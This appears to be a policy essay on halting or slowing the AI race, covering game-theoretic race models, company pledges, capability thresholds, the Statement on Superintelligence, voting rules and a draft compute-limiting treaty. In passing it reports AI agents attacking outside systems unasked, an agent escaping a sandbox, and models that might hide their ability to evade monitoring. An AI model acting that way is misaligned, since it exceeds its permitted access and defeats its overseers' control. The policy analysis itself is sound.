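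At most, the argument excuses someone who chooses the less dangerous of two bad options and would stop if the others did. It doesn't excuse speeding up the race or opposing a rule that would bind everyone. A person who builds only because rivals will build should be among the first to support an enforceable halt. But in his November essay, Amodei also rejects a pause because he thinks AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely, so a treaty that stopped authoritarian states would answer only part of his case.

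The argument also leaves out consent. A rival's willingness to endanger the public doesn't give a company the public's permission to do the same.

### Two kinds of race

Whether rivals can stop together depends on what each wants most. The table shows how good each outcome is for country A in two simple games. Country B's results are the same with the roles reversed.

| Country A's choice | Prisoner's dilemma, B waits | Prisoner's dilemma, B races | Stag hunt, B waits | Stag hunt, B races |
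|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, country A does better by racing whether or not country B races. Both countries race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by waiting. In the stag hunt, a country gets 4 if both wait and 3 if it races alone, so A prefers to wait if B waits and races only if it fears that B will.

The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Landemore and Tang think the AI race is like this, because a shared slowdown is worth more to everyone than a temporary lead that might ruin them all. They describe a race between companies inside a race between governments. American companies and officials resist binding rules by saying that China would win, so ending the race between governments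 would remove the main excuse for the race between companies.

In a stag hunt, enough trust makes waiting the better choice. If A thinks B will wait with probability p, waiting is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so A should wait if p is above one half. Trust is harder to sustain with more players. If everyone has to wait and each rival independently has a 90% chance of doing so, a company with six rivals can be 53% confident that they all will. With seven rivals, its confidence falls to 48%, so it should race.

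Landemore and Tang may be wrong about what governments want. Suppose a government values a shared slowdown at 6, sole possession of a controlled artelect at 10 and a catastrophe at 0. If it puts the risk of catastrophe at x, racing while its rival waits is worth 10(1 − x), which is more than 6 when x is below 40%. A government that puts the risk at 10% is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that puts it at 50% is in a stag hunt. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which sounds much more like the prisoner's dilemma.

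If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, inspectors and a trusted witness aren't enough, because a government that knew its rival was waiting would still want to race. It would also need to face a penalty for racing. In the table, a penalty of more than 1 makes waiting the better choice whatever the rival does, if every country that races is penalized. If inspectors catch only half of those who race, the penalty has to be more than 2. Countries sometimes cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas because each can punish the other in the next round, but a country that won control of the world with an artelect would not have to fear punishment.

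Evidence about risk could also change governments' incentives, since a government that came to believe the risk was high would no longer want to build artelects first. Shared safety research is therefore useful for diplomacy as well as engineering.

### Pledges to slow down

Companies have so far relied mostly on promises. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for slower improvement in AI because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He did not want companies to halt their work, but he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

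Within hours, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised outside evaluators the same access. Musk replied, "Dario is right." According to Landemore and Tang, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also called on the US government to back an international slowdown. Their employers could not promise this themselves, because no company can bind its rivals.

In response, the White House asked for less. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord that Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Each company agreed to have internal controls, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that several of these practices already existed and that existing safeguards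 sometimes fail. None of the four measures limits capability or speed. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start".

Under Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November, companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI says it suspended the training and testing of its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment), and that it lost ground to competitors as a result. A company can evidently pause on its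 own, but it has good reason to want its rivals bound too.

OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between. A model that always gives the correct word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss.

On 4 December Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but gave three objections. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports them with examples:

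- Loss misses what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a better loss than its o3 model but scores 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- Companies could change their training so that the loss looked worse without making the model any weaker.
- A limit on the first stage would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour.

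Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they are harder for outsiders to check, because a capable model might hide its ability to evade monitoring. A binding limit may need one crude measure that inspectors can verify and several better ones that could trigger a closer look.

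### Law, referendum and treaty

A pledge lasts only as long as a company wants to keep it. Other instruments bind more people, but each has a gap.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The companies that make it | They can change their minds |
| National law | Everyone in the country | Builders abroad |
| National referendum | Usually that country's government | Builders abroad, and a public that later changes its mind |
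| Treaty | The states that join | States that stay out, leave or cheat |

National law is the quickest instrument that carries penalties. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would take about six months to catch up. An agreement between the United States and China without wider enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. So a national law can allow time to negotiate a treaty, but it can't replace one.

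A referendum would give the decision more authority, but the two leading countries are unlikely to hold one. The US Constitution has no procedure for a national referendum, and China doesn't hold them. Californians can vote on state laws, and OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, but the companies could move and Congress could override the state. Referendums are most likely to be used in other countries, where a vote could oblige governments to push for a treaty and to refuse data centres until there is one.

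An American ballot question about banning superintelligence would need to define the term. Otherwise voters might think the ban covered the chatbots they use, because in September Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence".

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known proposal for a binding rule is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, which has more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that nobody should lift until

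1. scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and
2. it has "strong public buy-in".

The Statement allows the prohibition to be lifted only if most scientists think the system is safe and the public wants it, so either group can block the system. The Statement doesn't require anyone to lift the prohibition once both conditions hold, which leaves room for a permanent refusal.

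Dean Ball, a critic of the Statement, objected that enforcing it would take a global body with essentially unchecked power. He also worried about the word "until", because he couldn't see how researchers would show a system was safe if nobody could work on it. Mowshowitz collects the replies in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Max Tegmark argued that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Another defender said that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, reads it as forbidding only work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. He thinks nobody can prove such a system safe, and that the most anyone can do is reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

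Tegmark's reply defends signing a statement of principle, but it doesn't answer Ball's practical worry, because a child labour law can work in one country even if its neighbours have none. Ball's point about research is also fair, and a usable rule would have to specify which experiments could continue.

A reader of Mowshowitz's essay asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the two conditions. Probably none met them in advance. This would be a good objection to applying them to every invention, but few inventions could kill everyone.

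### What would count as strong public buy-in

The Statement doesn't define its second condition, so a future government could cite a favorable poll and claim to have met it. A definition would have to specify whether to count people, countries or both. Each choice gives some group surprising power. The table shows this for the case where governments vote on behalf of their whole populations, using the United Nations' population projections for 2026 and its 193 member states.

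| Approval needs | Who could approve a launch without anyone else | Who could block one |
|---|---|---|
| Governments with over half the world's people | The 7 most populous countries | The same 7 |
| Governments with two-thirds of the world's people | About 18 countries | China and India |
| A majority of countries | The 97 smallest, with under 4% of the world's people | Any 97 countries |
| A majority of countries that also hold over half the world's people | 97 countries, if enough of them are large | Either the 7 largest or the 97 smallest |

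India has about 1.48 billion people and China about 1.41 billion, which together is 34.8% of the world's 8.3 billion, slightly more than a third. If every other government voted yes, the yes side would have 5.41 billion votes, short of the 5.53 billion it would need.

This veto depends on governments casting all their citizens' votes as a bloc. If individuals voted and everyone elsewhere said yes, a launch would need the support of only about 4% of people in China and India. The veto will probably also fade, because the two countries' share of the world's population is likely to be nearer 30% by 2050. The Council of the European Union addresses a similar problem in its usual voting rule, under which states with more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law only if there are at least four of them.

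For artelects, though, letting China and India veto a launch isn't obviously a fault. A launch would put almost three billion of their people at risk, and a blocked launch can be proposed again. Letting them veto the prohibition would be much worse, since two governments could then overrule everyone else and keep it legal to build artelects.

Requiring a majority of both people and countries seems the best of these rules. Switzerland amends its constitution this way, counting voters and cantons. In 2020 just over half of Swiss voters approved a proposal to make companies liable for harm abroad, but it failed because most cantons rejected it. The rule stops either a few giant countries or many tiny ones from deciding for everyone. Raising both requirements to two-thirds would go too far, since the 65 smallest countries, with about 1% of the world's people, could then block a proposal the rest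 supported.

If a government casts its population's votes without asking its people, those votes don't show public support. Where people can't vote freely, organisers could hold a citizens' assembly with a secret ballot and publish the result beside the government's position. If the two disagreed, it would be hard to call the country's approval strong.

### Higher thresholds and dates for reopening

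Many constitutions require more than a simple majority for changes that are hard to undo. The usual objection is that this treats people unequally, because under a two-thirds rule 34% can defeat 66%. That objection is serious for ordinary laws but weaker for artelects, because people can reverse a mistaken decision not to build them but not a mistaken launch.

The same difference makes repeated votes risky. Suppose a public votes on a launch every five years for 50 years, and each vote has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance of at least one wrong approval in those ten votes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and one approval is enough for a launch. Requiring approval at two votes in a row would reduce the chance of a wrong launch to about 8%. The same mistaken belief might last from one vote to the next, so the second vote would protect people less than this suggests. The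 wait between votes would still give people time to notice a misleading campaign or a failed safety test.

The rule should say when the decision will be reconsidered. Otherwise a temporary ban could become permanent by neglect, as Bostrom fears. The ban could then expire unless people renewed it, or continue unless they lifted it. The first option lets a determined minority end the ban by blocking its renewal, so the second is safer for a decision that nobody can reverse. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty instead required its members to decide after 25 years how long it should continue. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, but they still meet about every five years to review it.

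A five-year review would suit artelects fairly well, with an earlier one if scientists reported a major advance in safety. Patients with a year to live would still find five years too long. Inspectors should also be able to call an emergency meeting if they found a secret project, because the public may have made its decision assuming there wasn't one.

### The draft international agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the most detailed plan for a ban in November 2025. They want to stop development before AI can automate AI research, and to maintain the halt for decades if necessary. People could keep using existing AI.

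The draft limits how much computing anyone may use to train a new model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The upper limit is strict enough that it would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

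Because better methods could produce stronger models from the same amount of computing, the draft also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. In the version of the plan published in conference proceedings, Scher and colleagues add that they expect governments to draw on their experience of restricting research into nuclear and chemical weapons.

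Checking compliance starts with the chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would visit these facilities to check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones, and would also interview researchers.

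The chip limit supports the training limit, as a rough calculation shows. If each of 16 chips does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they reach 10²² in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Someone could therefore break the approval rule at home quite easily, but breaking the ban would take much longer. A hundred such groups of chips could reach 10²⁴ in a week if their owner could link them efficiently, so inspectors have to look for networks of small sites as well as large buildings.

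Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement has substantial drawbacks. The world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections might leak secrets. The agreement could also help authoritarian rule, though they think the present race is more likely to do so. They accept that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

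They thought the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at the time, but a year later that is less certain. The technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies from 10²⁶ FLOP, so a limit at that level may miss some of the most capable models. The draft's ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, but that threshold would also have to keep falling as methods improved, until it began to cover ordinary scientific computing. If AI systems can soon do the research themselves, interviews with human researchers will also reveal less.

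### Authoritarian states and concentrated power

The most common objection to any such agreement is that an authoritarian government would sign it and cheat. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that this can happen, and satellites can't monitor an AI project by counting missiles. But the Biological Weapons Convention didn't require the Soviet Union to admit inspectors. A government that cheated on the draft agreement would have to hide thousands of chips, the electricity they used and everyone who worked with them. Democracies could cheat too, especially through military programmes, so China would want to inspect sites in Nevada just as the United States would want to inspect sites in Xinjiang.

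Imperfect inspection can still be useful. If a secret project could use only a small fraction of the chips it could have used openly, it would probably take much longer, giving inspectors more chances to find it. Inspection would help least if a breakthrough made the chips unnecessary.

Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of racing to stay ahead of an authoritarian state: the rival might win, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control of what it builds. Beating China would not protect anyone from the last. Amodei writes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is far from a treaty, but it would help each side tell an accident from an attack.

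Enforcement might also start a war. The draft allows sanctions and, if necessary, action to "disrupt" a project outside the agreement, which could mean a cyberattack or something more violent. A government that believed it was close to building an artelect might fight to protect its project, so the agreement should list milder steps and specify who may order the harsher ones.

Ball's fear of unchecked power applies to the draft, which puts the United States and China in charge through an executive council that could later admit other members. The two countries have about 21% of the world's people. A small council could react quickly if someone found a secret project. But it could also change the limits, and two governments that controlled nearly all the world's AI chips might agree to build an artelect for themselves.

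In response to Amodei, the Toda Peace Institute proposes giving the power to certify and restrict dangerous systems to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any single coalition. It also wants the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks to have a central role in setting standards. A larger body would be slower and might let in governments that want the rules to fail.

One compromise is to let the council tighten the limits by itself but loosen them only with the approval of most countries and most people. Governments could still break that rule, but they would have to do so openly or deceive their own inspectors.

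### Referendum campaigns shaped by AI

A manipulated campaign can undermine a public vote. The political scientist David Altman warns in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) that AI can draft ballot proposals, organise signature collection and write a different message for every voter. He imagines a European country in 2029 where fake neighbours and retired soldiers argue online for mass deportations, and the proposal passes with 58% of the vote. The nearest real precedent is a fabricated recording of a candidate that circulated days before Slovakia's 2023 election, and nobody knows how many votes it changed.

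A vote on artelects would be more tempting to manipulate than most votes. AI companies would have a huge stake in the result, and many voters would ask those companies' chatbots how to vote. A misaligned system might also have goals that a yes vote would serve.

David Altman recommends marks on AI-generated content, independent audits of algorithms, and AI platforms run in the public interest. Marks will deter honest campaigners more than foreign agents, who can use models that don't add them. Audits would be more useful in a vote on artelects if auditors tested what the leading chatbots told voters about artelects and published the answers during the campaign.

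High thresholds and second votes also help. If 49% of voters truly support a launch, a deceptive campaign has to persuade just over 1% of the electorate to get a simple majority, but nearly 18% to get two-thirds. If a launch also needs a second yes two years later, the deception has to last, and journalists have two years to expose it. Neither rule stops a campaign from persuading people not to adopt a prohibition in the first place. That is a reason to vote on a prohibition before AI becomes more persuasive, as it likely will.
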